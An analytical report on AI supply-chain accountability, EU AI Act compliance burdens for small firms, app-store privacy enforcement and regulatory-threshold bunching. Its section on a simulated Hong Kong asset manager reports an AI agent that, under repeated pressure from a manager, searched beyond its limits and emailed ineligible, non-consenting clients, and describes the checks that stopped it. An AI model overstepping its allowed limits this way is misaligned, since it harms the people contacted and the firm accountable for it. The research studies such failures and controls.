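Small customers can rarely negotiate. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) explains that a large supplier depends little on any one customer, while the customer may depend on the supplier for its whole product. It argues that suppliers use this imbalance to keep control of their technology while disclaiming responsibility for what it does. Software companies that sold programs on disks in the 1990s did much the same, but a company that runs its software on its own servers can also change or withdraw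 it after the sale.

### What the AI Act lets a contract shift

A contract can settle which company does the paperwork and which one pays if something goes wrong, but it usually can't change which company the law holds responsible. Data-protection law works similarly. Cobbe and colleagues note that AI suppliers often describe themselves in contracts as mere processors of their customers' data, a role with fewer duties, but the EU's Court of Justice looks at what each company actually does.

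Under one exception in Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that becomes the provider of a high-risk system by putting its name on it can agree with the original provider to divide the duties differently.

A supplier can't use a contract to escape its duty to tell companies that build on its general-purpose model what the model can and can't do. Openly licensed models without systemic risk are exempt from this duty. For high-risk products, Article 25 also requires a component's supplier to agree in writing with the product's provider on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Most openly licensed components are exempt from this requirement, but openly licensed general-purpose models are not. Signing an agreement with everyone who downloads a model's weights seems impractical.

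Some suppliers may prefer to forbid high-risk uses. If the maker of an AI system, such as a finished chatbot, clearly prohibits customers from turning it into a high-risk system, Article 25 excuses the maker from giving documents to a company that does so anyway. This exemption refers only to systems, so the maker of a model still has to provide the general information. But a customer that has broken the supplier's terms would struggle to insist on a written agreement for help, so it would have all the duties of a high-risk provider and less help in meeting them.

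A supplier can shift even more duties to a customer by keeping its model out of the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the supplier has clearly excluded the EU market and another company builds the model into a product it sells in the EU, that company counts as the model's provider. A start-up in this position would face the much higher maximum fines for providers of general-purpose models.

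Cobbe and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the Act because it could have made a customer responsible for how a model was trained and tested, while the company that trained it had no duties. They expected some customers to claim compliance they had no means of achieving. The final Act addresses part of this objection by giving model makers their own duties, but the customer still has to vouch for a product whose most important part, the model, it can't inspect.

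Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to ban recruitment tools altogether. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid automating high-stakes actions in employment without human review. Anthropic sets additional requirements for high-risk uses, but Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's human-oversight rule covers only answers shown to consumers. A start-up selling to employers might therefore have to provide for human review under OpenAI's terms but not Anthropic's, although the AI Act will require human oversight whichever supplier it uses.

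### Who owes what for a CV-screening tool?

Suppose a 20-person company in Lisbon uses a model hosted by a frontier lab to build a tool that ranks CVs, and launches it in 2028. The Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply by then. The table lists the main duties.

| Duty | Who owes it | What it needs from the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Document the model and explain its abilities and limits to customers | The lab | Not applicable |
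| Find and reduce risks, such as bias against older applicants | The Lisbon company | Known weaknesses and the results of bias tests |
| Check the data used to build and test the tool | The Lisbon company | Information about the model's training data |
| Write technical documentation and keep the tool accurate and secure | The Lisbon company | Details of the model version and notice of changes |
| Let a person oversee the tool and overrule it | The Lisbon company | Very little |
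| Show that the tool meets the requirements, and report serious incidents | The Lisbon company | Test evidence and quick help in tracing faults |
| Follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the tool, and inform applicants | The employer using the tool | Nothing directly, but it relies on the Lisbon company's instructions |

The Lisbon company can do some of this alone. It can test for bias by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name or age and comparing the rankings. If it finds a problem, it can't examine the model's training data to learn why. Wan and colleagues found that frontier labs disclose little about that data.

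Suppliers can also change the model or end the contract. OpenAI promises in its 2025 agreement to give notice if an update materially reduces what the service can do. But an update might come without warning if it leaves the service just as capable and only changes how it ranks applicants. The small company's earlier tests would then no longer be valid for its product. Anthropic can end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, which leaves a small company a month to find and test a replacement.

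Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a company can't see, typically one or two companies away. The Lisbon company knows its lab but probably not the firms that labelled the lab's data. The lab knows that the Lisbon company has an account but may not know which employers use the tool, or how. Managing the tool's risks requires knowledge of both the model and its use, and no company has all of it.

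*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that some risks arise only when technologies from several companies interact. The lab's model might summarise every CV accurately, for example, but the tool would still put many mothers at a disadvantage if the Lisbon company's scoring rule deducted points for gaps in employment. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Here the Lisbon company would answer for the scoring rule, and the lab for any biases in its model that it knew about and could have fixed.

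Engineers often assume that someone else in the supply chain will deal with the harms an AI system might cause. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI at universities, in open-source projects and at companies of all sizes. One had assembled a translation system from existing parts and released it for others to use. He knew its translations could be biased but expected the next engineer to know that too, and thought the client was ultimately responsible. People who worked further from the finished product saw fewer harms as their concern. Those closer to it felt they had more control, and one said his company vetted its customers.

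The interviews show how some engineers thought before the AI Act existed, but not how often harm followed. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the likely result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another. There is little evidence on how common this is. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), researchers have documented few of the relationships between companies in these chains. Nobody has counted how often a supplier refuses a small customer the information it needs, or how often the customer launches anyway.

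### What happened when Google policed children's apps

App developers also depend on much larger companies. They sell through Google's or Apple's store and build their apps partly from other companies' ready-made code, called software development kits (SDKs), which can show advertisements or count users.

American law generally requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal data from a child under 13. *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues, 2018) tested 5,855 free Android apps in Google's programme for families, whose developers had all promised Google that they obeyed this law. A program tapped and swiped at random in each app for ten minutes while the researchers recorded what data left the phone. No parent had given consent, so an app that sent personal data during the test would probably also send a child's data without consent.

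An automated test found possible violations in 57% of the apps, often caused by SDKs. In a trial with 401 apps, the test's random tapping missed 39% of the screens that a human tester found, so it probably missed some violations too.

In 19% of the children's apps, an SDK collected personal data even though its supplier's terms banned its use in such apps. The advertising companies had little reason to object because they received the data. A model supplier that bans high-risk uses but never checks for them could also expect many customers to ignore the ban.

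The law exempts stores that merely offer other companies' apps, but Google tightened its rules anyway. It barred children's apps from collecting the advertising ID, a number that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps. It also allowed apps made mainly for children to use only approved advertising SDKs. From 2022 it required developers to post a privacy label stating what data their app collects and shares.

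Alomar, Reardon and colleagues tested 7,377 children's apps in 2023 for *The Effect of Platform Policies on App Privacy Compliance* (2025). They found that 8.8% of the apps sent the advertising ID, down from 59% in the earlier study, and 0.1% sent the phone's location, down from 3%. Among apps that used code from Unity, a large advertising supplier, 61% correctly identified their users to Unity as children, up from 16.5%.

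The labels were much worse. Of the 657 apps that still sent personal data such as the advertising ID, 399 had an inaccurate label or none. A likely reason is that Google could restrict the advertising ID and the SDKs directly, but relied on developers to describe their own apps. German firms had responded to the GDPR in the opposite way, by improving their documents more than their readers' understanding.

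Some developers may not have known what their apps were doing. AdColony, an advertising company, offered several settings for children's apps, but only one stopped its code from collecting the advertising ID. Of the 34 apps that sent AdColony the ID, 26 had switched on one of the other settings, so their developers had told AdColony that the apps were for children.

Alomar and colleagues also surveyed developers, and 53 of the 2,378 they invited replied. Of those 53, 60% did not use tools to check what data their apps sent before filling in the label. One said of the questions, "Sometimes we know the answer, sometimes we choose at random". About 40% knew that Google might remove an app with the wrong privacy settings. Those who replied may have been unusually interested in privacy.

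### Why the fall may not be Google's doing

Reyes and colleagues tested only apps in Google's family programme, whereas the later study also included apps found by searching for words such as "kid" and "toddler". Among the 3,684 apps that displayed Google's family badge, which are the closest match to the earlier sample, 19% sent the advertising ID. Leaving out data sent to Google's own analytics service lowers that to 10%. The fall is still large, but probably smaller than in the headline figures.

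During those five years, American regulators also brought cases over children's privacy, the GDPR and a Californian privacy law took effect, and the 2018 study itself drew attention to the problem. There was no similar group of apps outside Google's new rules to use as a comparison. Alomar and colleagues say only that the new rules are the likely cause.

Some of the improvement may also come from apps leaving the store. The number of tested apps without a privacy label fell from 2,189 to 499 between two rounds of tests in 2023, while Google was warning developers about their labels. Only 177 of the apps tested both times had added a label. Most of the drop came from apps that the researchers did not test again, some because the store no longer offered them.

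Neither study compares large and small developers. The later one covered apps from 3,390 developers, about two apps each. Many of these developers were presumably small, but the researchers did not measure their size. The results suggest that a powerful supplier can change the behaviour of thousands of companies at once, but they don't show that a supplier has more influence over small ones.

### Could AI suppliers do the same?

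A lab that hosts its own model has some of Google's power. Anthropic can suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking the law or its policies, and customers must answer reasonable questions about how they use the model. OpenAI can also suspend customers and, under its agreement, use their data to enforce its policies. For a start-up with one product, losing access to the model could be worse than a fine for breaking the high-risk rules.

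Until October 2022, developers had to submit an application to OpenAI and wait for its approval, a process somewhat like an app store's review. The next month OpenAI stopped requiring them to register and said it would monitor for violations instead. It now requires prior approval in a few cases, such as services that give other people direct access to its models. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that AI suppliers could check who their customers are and what they intend to do, as banks must.

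Many AI violations would be harder to detect than a forbidden number leaving a phone. The lab could see that the Lisbon company was sending it CVs, but not whether an employer's staff read the rankings critically or simply accepted them. Bias may be detectable only across thousands of applicants. A supplier could more easily police rules it can check in its own records, such as a ban on asking the model to infer job applicants' emotions.

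The supplier's interests may not match the public's. A supplier loses revenue when it suspends a customer, and some of its rules protect its own business. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both forbid customers from using their models to develop competing ones. A start-up that competes with its supplier, as Cursor did, might reasonably worry about why the supplier is investigating it.

A start-up that one lab cuts off can also try another lab or download an open model, whereas an Android developer that Google removes loses access to most of its customers.

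Once a company has downloaded a model's weights, the original developer can't suspend that company's use of them. The developer could sue over a breach of the licence, but would first have to discover the breach, and a permissive licence may contain no relevant rule. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) argues that the way a developer releases a model should affect who is responsible for it. Many small companies pay someone else to run open models for them, as Cursor did when it used Kimi through Fireworks AI. Such a host could suspend a customer much as a lab can, but no supplier can do this to a start-up that runs the weights on its own computers.

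## How do product start-ups cope, and what helps them comply?

A product start-up can't leave compliance to its model supplier, so someone on a small team has to work out what the law requires. Researchers know little about how well start-ups do this, because EU duties for high-risk products don't begin until December 2027. Most evidence so far is about what companies expect and how they are preparing.

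### What companies say about the AI Act

In 2022 the German organisation appliedAI and several national AI associations surveyed 113 European AI start-ups about the draft AI Act. About a third expected their product to count as high-risk, and 16% were considering giving up AI or leaving the EU. The survey may overstate start-ups' concerns, because the associations represent AI companies and worried start-ups had the most reason to answer.

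*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) reports on 15 interviews and a 15-person workshop from September and October 2025. Participants came from start-ups, large companies and civil-society groups, and the researchers chose them for their range of views, not as a representative sample. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association supported it through its network.

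Some small companies had started preparing early. Empion, which sells AI for human resources, had already analysed its risks and tested its systems. Its head of research called the requirements "by no means unfeasible". At Tiplu, a maker of medical software, the head of compliance had spent about a year and a half working through the Act with one developer who was interested in regulation.

Yet the same Empion manager said that compliance was "virtually impossible" for smaller companies, partly because the Act was about a thousand pages long. The official English text is 144 pages long. The law's reputation may put some founders off before they have read it.

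Interviewees told Hacker and colleagues that other companies had postponed the work until there were authorities to enforce the law, and that some avoided high-risk products altogether. Some firms described their products using distinctions that the Act doesn't recognise, so that customers would think the strict rules didn't apply.

Little of this was illegal at the time. It also turned out to be good business, because the EU later postponed the high-risk duties, and companies that had rushed to meet the August 2026 deadline spent money earlier than they needed to. Founders who remember that may take the next deadline less seriously.

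Customers were already asking about the Act. Tiplu had seen tenders that required a product to meet all present and future legal requirements, which no supplier can honestly promise. Interviewees also said that customers preferred large suppliers, which they assumed were more compliant. A start-up can therefore lose a sale over a law that doesn't yet apply to it, much as small advertising suppliers lost business from websites when the GDPR took effect.

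Fifteen interviews can't show how common any of this is. Companies that ignore the law are also unlikely to volunteer for a study about it, so most of what the interviewees said about evasive firms was about other companies.

### Where the 17% comes from

The most quoted estimate of the Act's cost is that it adds 17% to the price of an AI system. The Brussels research institute CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, produced the estimate in a study for the European Commission, published in April 2021. They took a hypothetical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop and estimated that meeting the draft Act's requirements on data, documentation, user information, human oversight and accuracy would add about €29,000, or 17%.

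CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) explains that the figure covers only high-risk systems, which the study assumed were 10% of all AI systems. It also applies only to a company that doesn't already meet any of the requirements. Most developers check their product's accuracy even when no law requires it. The Commission allowed for such work in its impact assessment and estimated €6,000 to €7,000 for the same system, or about 4%.

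The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the 17% very differently in its estimate of the total cost, which Mueller announced in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. According to CEPS, the Center had probably multiplied 17% by all investment in AI. If only a tenth of that investment goes to high-risk systems, the same calculation gives about €3 billion, even if no company already meets any of the requirements.

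The 10% assumption may be too low for start-ups, because a third of those in the 2022 survey expected to be classed as high-risk. But lawmakers later narrowed the category by excluding some systems that do only minor or preparatory tasks, so the survey may overstate the share.

Later writers often leave out the assumptions. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) says that complying with the Act could make up as much as 17% of an AI system's total cost. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) applies the 17% to compliance assessments alone, and also gives an estimate of €7,500 per assessment. Both numbers can be right only for a project that costs about €44,000. The €31 billion figure still appeared in March 2026 in the headline of an article by the head of the trade association DigitalEurope, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026).

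A start-up's largest compliance cost may be fixed, so a percentage is a poor guide to what it will pay. The 2021 study estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Mueller warned that a small company could pay up to €400,000, which seems to be the highest set-up cost plus one year's maintenance.

CEPS objected that a company that already had a quality system would pay much less. The interviews support this for regulated industries. N26, an online bank, said about 90% of the Act's conformity assessment overlapped with existing banking rules, and Tiplu said human oversight was the only really new requirement for companies like it.

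A new start-up outside those industries usually has no such system. For the imaginary Dublin recruitment company with €2 million in turnover, setting one up would cost 10% to 17% of a year's revenue, at least three times the largest fine it could receive for not having one. The 2026 law lets most SMEs use a simpler system, but nobody yet knows how much that will save.

Technical standards may add to the work of complying. *Making digital regulation work* estimates that a company needs 6 to 12 months to put one standard into practice. It counts about 35 standards planned for the AI Act, though no single company should need all of them. The article called for a delay of at least a year, which the EU has since granted.

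All of these figures are forecasts based on the draft law or on plans for carrying it out. No one can measure the actual costs until companies have to comply.

### An AI agent at a small asset manager

A company can know the rules and still fail to pass them on to the software that does the work. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, tested this by simulating a Hong Kong asset management firm with 38 staff, no security team and a compliance consultant who comes in two days a month. The firm deploys AI rather than selling it, but the test is relevant to start-ups that sell AI agents because they have to decide how customers will set limits for those agents.

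The agent's job was to email quarterly results to clients. It was allowed to email only existing clients who counted as professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. The database held 415 invented contacts with the kinds of errors found in small firms' records, such as missing consent dates and contradictory duplicate entries. In the version used for the main comparison, only 14 people met all three conditions. The agent could search the contacts, look up portfolios, open documents and send emails, which the simulation recorded but didn't deliver.

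In one set of runs, the agent's standing instructions gave the task and the three limits in a single sentence. In the other, they described the agent only as helping with client communications and quarterly reporting. A simulated manager then complained up to six times that the agent had reached too few people. The manager never told it to break a rule, but demanded "a serious number by end of day". Voroshilov ran each version 15 times with a model from DeepSeek, then tested four controls on the version without stated limits: a written purpose, a restricted search tool, a log and a check before each email.

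| Set-up, all with six complaints | Runs with searches beyond the limits | Runs that emailed ineligible people |
|---|---|---|
| Limits stated | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Limits not stated | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| All four controls | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Written purpose, log and final check | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Log and final check only | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The paper's summary reports two failures in 15 for the agent with stated limits, but that figure comes from a shorter test with three complaints. Under equal pressure, the agent with stated limits failed four times and the agent without them failed 13 times. If the instructions made no difference, a gap at least this wide would occur in only about one in 400 such experiments.

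In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people, of whom 206 (94%) were ineligible. Voroshilov says the firm had no lawful basis to contact any of the 206, and mentions an offence carrying up to three years in prison. But that offence concerns marketing without consent, and only 131 of the 220 had no demonstrable consent. The rest of the 206 were ineligible for other reasons, such as not being professional investors. Most runs reached far fewer people, and at least one reached nobody.

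The agent chose the wrong recipients. Reading the emails would not have revealed this, because each one was accurate and well written. The check before sending stopped every unlawful email even without a written purpose, but the agent kept trying, took about twice as many steps and in two runs reached no one. Writing the limits down took fewer steps and let the agent finish its work.

Voroshilov's figures don't quite fit his further claim that the agent dropped whichever limit was easiest to drop, regardless of its legal importance. In one database, the agent kept the consent rule, even though ignoring it would have enlarged the audience to 140 people and ignoring investor status to only 94. It dropped the consent rule in another database, where ignoring investor status would have brought the total to just 19. The agent may have kept the consent rule until there was no other way to satisfy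 the manager.

A simulation like this can show that a failure is possible and that changing one thing in the same set-up makes it rarer, but not how often real firms leave limits out of their instructions or real managers push this hard. Voroshilov calls the result an existence proof. He never tested the vague instructions without pressure, so the experiment doesn't show whether vagueness alone would have caused trouble. He reproduced the failure on a second model, GPT-4o, but only in two runs that he cut short.

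The design also partly determines the result, since an agent with no knowledge of the professional-investor rule is unlikely to follow it. Voroshilov devised the data, the complaints and the controls, scored the results alone, and has a commercial interest in advising Hong Kong firms on AI governance. He released the code and the records of every run, so others can check his work.

### Character.AI

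Few young AI companies have faced safety claims as serious as those against Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Two former Google engineers founded the company in 2021. It trained its own models, so it was a smaller model maker as well as a product company. Its app attracted about 20 million monthly users.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. She alleged that the company had designed a product that made children dependent on it and released it without adequate safeguards. Other families brought similar cases. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, and in January 2026 the company agreed to settle her case and several others. No court decided whether the product had caused the deaths and injuries. Kentucky also sued the company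 that January.

Character.AI announced new safety features when Garcia filed her suit, introduced a separate model for teenagers that December, and barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. The lawsuits probably contributed to these changes, but other pressures may have too. Federal regulators opened an inquiry in September 2025, and California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. The ban on open-ended chats, the strongest protection, came more than a year after the first lawsuit, when millions of people had already used the product.

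Garcia also sued Google, which had reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and had rehired its founders. Google denied responsibility but joined the settlement. Holding a richer, connected company liable, as Shavell suggests, can give victims someone able to pay, but most start-ups have no ties to a company like Google.

### Bought certificates

A start-up with no compliance staff can pay another company to help it obtain the certificates its customers ask for. Delve, founded by two students who left MIT in 2023, sold software that it said would use AI to do this quickly, and reached a valuation of $300 million. The certificates covered security and data protection rather than the AI Act.

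In 2026 a former customer, posting under a pseudonym, accused the AI start-up Delve of producing fake compliance reports and using auditors that were fronts for dubious certification companies abroad (The Tech, *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*, 2026). Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* adds that Delve allegedly gave different customers identical reports and invented evidence of security controls.

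Delve's founders deny this, calling the posts a smear campaign that mixed invented claims with out-of-context screenshots. The company said its reports looked alike because the industry uses standard templates. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, and customers including the software company Lovable said they were moving to competitors. Neither step proves the accusations, because an investor or customer might cut ties just to avoid the publicity. No court or regulator is known to have confirmed the accusations, so the case can't be used as evidence that bought certificates replaced real security work.

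The incentives behind the accusation exist whether or not it is true. A start-up often buys a certificate because a large customer won't sign without one. If the customer would accept either of two certificates, the start-up has reason to choose the quicker and cheaper one, and it may have no one who can judge the difference. It remains responsible for the data whichever it chooses. An American company that mishandles patients' records can't defend itself just by producing a certificate.

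### Waiting for the inspector

Small firms relied on outsiders for compliance before AI rules existed. *Enforced Self-Regulation, Prescription, and Conceptions of Compliance within Small Businesses* (Fairman and Yapp, 2005) found that owners of small food businesses in Britain rarely checked their premises against the law themselves. They tended to assume they were complying until an inspector said otherwise, and to treat compliance as doing what the inspector had asked for at the last visit.

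Much of the AI Act requires firms to assess their own risks, which works badly for owners who wait to be told what to do. Several people Hacker and colleagues interviewed also wanted exact instructions. One asked for a 20-page brochure, and others wanted templates and a single office to call. But unlike a café owner, who will eventually meet an inspector, an AI start-up that waits for instructions may never get a visit.

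Inspections can reduce harm as well as tell owners what to fix. California randomly selects some workplaces in dangerous industries for safety inspections. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared inspected workplaces with similar ones that were eligible but not selected, and found 9.4% fewer injuries at the inspected workplaces and no detectable loss of jobs. The random selection makes this stronger evidence than most studies of inspection, though injuries are much easier to count than biased rankings of job applicants.

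No regulator can visit every start-up. In the late 1990s Massachusetts had the same problem with dry cleaners, photo processors and printers, many of them unknown to its environmental agency. Its Environmental Results Program replaced permits with self-certification. Each business received a workbook in plain language and filled in a yearly checklist, which a senior person had to sign as true. A business that was breaking a rule had to say so and give a date for fixing it.

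Inspectors then visited a random sample of the businesses. With 100 visits, the state could estimate, to within about ten percentage points, what share of an industry followed a given rule. It could also check whether owners had filled in their forms honestly. Massachusetts reported improvements in many, but not all, of the practices it measured. Because it mostly compared the same industries before and after the programme began, some of the improvement may have had other causes, such as newer equipment.

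The AI Act also relies on self-certification. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, the provider checks its own product and signs a declaration that it complies. The Act doesn't require authorities to inspect a random sample of them. Unless they do so anyway, a start-up's signed declaration will show only formal compliance, and nobody will know how many declarations are true.

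### Sandboxes and help desks

Britain's financial regulator opened a sandbox in 2016 where companies could test products under its supervision. It accepted 50 of the 146 companies that applied to the first two rounds, so most applicants got no help from the sandbox.

In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) compared companies that had entered the British sandbox with companies that entered later or not at all. Entry increased the capital a company raised by about 15% and made it about 50% more likely to raise any capital. One explanation is that a place in the sandbox reassures investors who can't judge a young company's legal risks.

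The regulator picked companies it considered promising, which might explain some of the difference, although comparing early entrants with later ones reduces that problem. A larger limitation is that the study measured how much money start-ups raised, not whether they complied. A start-up may raise more because it has become safer, or only because investors trust the regulator's choice.

Under the AI Act, authorities in a sandbox can advise a company on its duties and stop a test that puts people at serious risk. The company gets documents it can use to show that its product complies. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, authorities can't fine a company that follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith, though the company still has to pay for any harm it causes to others. The paper argues that sandboxes give companies legal certainty and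 reduce risk, but it doesn't measure either effect. Spain opened the first national sandbox for high-risk systems.

Joining also takes up a small company's time. The head of Zana Technologies, a health-technology company, told Hacker and colleagues that start-ups would need financial support to take part. Without that support, the places may go to companies that already have someone to fill in the application.

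A help desk can reach far more companies. In October 2025 the European Commission opened the AI Act Service Desk, which answers questions and has an online tool to help companies work out which duties apply to them. It meets part of the demand for a single office to call, but it can do little about companies that know the rules and are waiting to see whether anyone enforces them.

### Can AI check compliance?

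Start-ups that can't afford a lawyer may ask a language model whether their product complies. Marino and colleagues tested how closely models agree with legal experts about compliance. They used a model to write 120 extracts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. Each extract dealt with one article of the AI Act, on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight or accuracy. The researchers designed two-thirds of the extracts to contain a violation.

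Six people with legal training scored the extracts from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely), with three people scoring each extract. Ten language models then did the same task, and the researchers compared their scores with the experts' middle score for each extract. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, scoring within one point of the experts on all but seven of the 120 extracts.

Weaker models often scored too high. OpenAI's o3 mini gave a higher score than the experts on 54.2% of the extracts and a lower one on only 1.7%. Scoring too high is the more dangerous mistake for a start-up, because nobody then takes the second look that a warning would prompt. Asking another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh made it less prone to this mistake, but its scores then matched the experts' less well by every other measure. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

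The experts didn't always agree either. On one extract about credit scoring, two gave the highest score and the third gave the lowest. Because the group included law students and no court had yet interpreted the Act, a model that matches the middle score is matching an educated guess about what the law means.

The test also covers only documents. A well-written description of human oversight doesn't show whether anyone at the company really oversees the product, and Marino and colleagues warn that developers could adjust their documents until they pass. Marino and Lane propose going further, with one program that continually inspects an AI system and another that fixes any violations. The inspecting program would need complete, current and verified information about the system, including data from outside suppliers. They acknowledge that verifying it is an unsolved problem.

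## Do firms stay small, or look small, to escape the rules?

A company can also escape a rule by staying below the size at which it applies. Economists look for this by counting the firms of each size. Normally, slightly fewer firms have 50 employees than 49, and slightly fewer have 49 than 48. If a duty starts at 50 employees, and unusually many firms have 49 while unusually few have just over that, some of the firms at 49 are probably there on purpose. Economists call this pattern bunching.

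Bunching shows that firms' reported size responds to the rule. It doesn't show whether they stopped hiring, which is lawful avoidance, or miscounted their staff, which may be evasion.

### French firms with 49 employees

French law adds several duties when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must set up a works council, which represents its staff, with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. It must also form a health and safety committee, share profits with employees and report its employment contracts to the government every month.

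*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used French tax records from 1995 to 2007 and based its main estimates on manufacturers in 2000. Far fewer firms had 50 employees than 49. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had the same number the next year, compared with 4% of firms with 47. Firms just below 50 employees were also unusually productive, as one would expect if some would otherwise have grown.

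The researchers estimated the cost of the rules from this pattern by using the fact that firm sizes usually follow a power law, which means that on a graph with logarithmic scales, the number of firms falls in a straight line as size increases. A purely fixed cost at 50 employees would create a crowd of firms below the threshold and a gap above it, after which the original line would continue. A cost for every employee would also make the larger firms smaller and shift the rest of the line down, as happens in the French data.

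In their model, a firm's best size is

*n* = (*αθ* / *τw*)<sup>1/(1 − *θ*)</sup>,

where *α* is the manager's ability, *w* the wage, *τ* the factor by which the duties multiply labour costs, and *θ* a measure of how well output keeps up as the firm grows. The researchers set *θ* at 0.8, which makes the exponent 5, and estimated *τ* at 1.023. The duties therefore cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. If wages stayed the same, firms above the threshold would be about 11% smaller. The researchers put the actual reduction at about 5%, because weaker demand for workers also lowers wages.

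They estimated that the rules cost France 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These figures leave out most of the benefits, such as fewer accidents. A later summary, *Size-based regulations and firm growth* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2017), puts the implicit tax at 3.5% in transport but only 0.8% in business services. Software is probably more like business services than like factories.

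The cluster of firms at 49 employees may reflect under-reporting, though, because the tax records contain the number of employees each firm declared. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues recounted employees from payroll records, which list every job, and the cluster disappeared (*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, 2022). Many firms that declared 49 employees had more. The share of firms that understated their size jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees tended to leave out one, firms with 51 left out two, and so on.

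A false headcount on a tax return carried no tax penalty, while errors in payroll records could bring heavy fines. The declared headcount was also often the only one unions and employees could look up. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25% to 60% once declared size passed 49, but hardly changed when actual size passed 50. The law bases the duty to have a works council on actual staff, in full-time equivalents, which means many of these firms were breaking the law. Some managers may not have known, because the legal headcount is hard to calculate. Firms that understated their size kept growing about as fast as the others.

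Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting but doubted that it mattered much, because France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more staff, and firms near the threshold also seemed to invest more per worker and use longer hours. But underreporting headcount could also make investment and hours per worker look higher. A firm that hid two of its 51 workers would appear to have 4% more hours per worker, and the observed rise was 3.6%.

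Their cost estimate comes mainly from the shortage of larger firms, which they also found in payroll data, and only partly from the cluster of firms with 49 employees. But they assume that firms above the threshold obey the rules, and Askenazy and colleagues found that many did not.

### American companies and the audit rule

After several accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. One of its costliest provisions requires a listed company to pay an outside auditor to vouch for its internal financial controls. Companies are exempt if their public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, is below $75 million.

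Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found that companies' floats bunched just below $25 million, $75 million and $700 million, three thresholds for disclosure and governance rules. The bunching at each threshold appeared only in the years when that threshold applied. Companies kept their float down by replacing shares with debt. They also paid out more to shareholders and released more bad news in the second quarter of their financial year, when the law measures float, but not in the third. Although this lowered the measure the law used, their investment and operations did not detectably shrink.

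Excess debt is costly, so when a company takes it on to escape a rule, the cost of the debt indicates roughly what the rule would have cost. *Regulatory costs of being public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) uses this reasoning to estimate that each set of rules costs companies near the thresholds 1.2% to 1.8% of their market value. The estimate relies on other researchers' figures for the cost of excess debt.

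Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, gives less weight to the bunching at $75 million. He expected 1,121 observations (each one company in one year) just below the threshold between 2003 and 2015, and found 151 more. Nearly all the excess came before 2010, even though companies still had a reason to stay below the threshold after Congress made the exemption permanent that year. Weak bunching can mean that a rule costs little to follow or that it is hard to avoid. Dharmapala thinks companies can manage their float fairly easily, so he doubts that the rule is as burdensome as its critics claim.

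Some companies may also have looked smaller on paper. Dharmapala cites a 2016 study by Gao, which found that companies expecting higher audit costs classified more of their shares as insider-owned, which excludes those shares from the float. But Ewens and colleagues found no significant change in insider ownership.

A company can also escape all these rules by never listing its shares. Ewens and colleagues estimated in 2022 that removing the rules' costs would have raised the yearly chance that a venture-backed company went public from 0.95% to 1.4%. This increase would have reversed only 7.4% of the decline in listings since 2000.

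### Dangerous work in firms with few assets

A firm that can't pay for the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it, so a rich company may gain by leaving dangerous work to a poor one. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied work that exposes people to hazards that make them ill many years later. By the time the workers sue, a small employer may have paid out its profits and closed.

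Researchers used a regression to examine how fast small companies entered the American economy between 1967 and 1980, as liability rules changed. They linked the new rules to substantial changes in the entry of small companies into risky industries, and suspected that large firms were shedding hazardous work. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb found a similar pattern in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*. Where employees' exposure to hazardous materials created legal risk, firms handled fewer stages of production themselves and small firms did more of the work.

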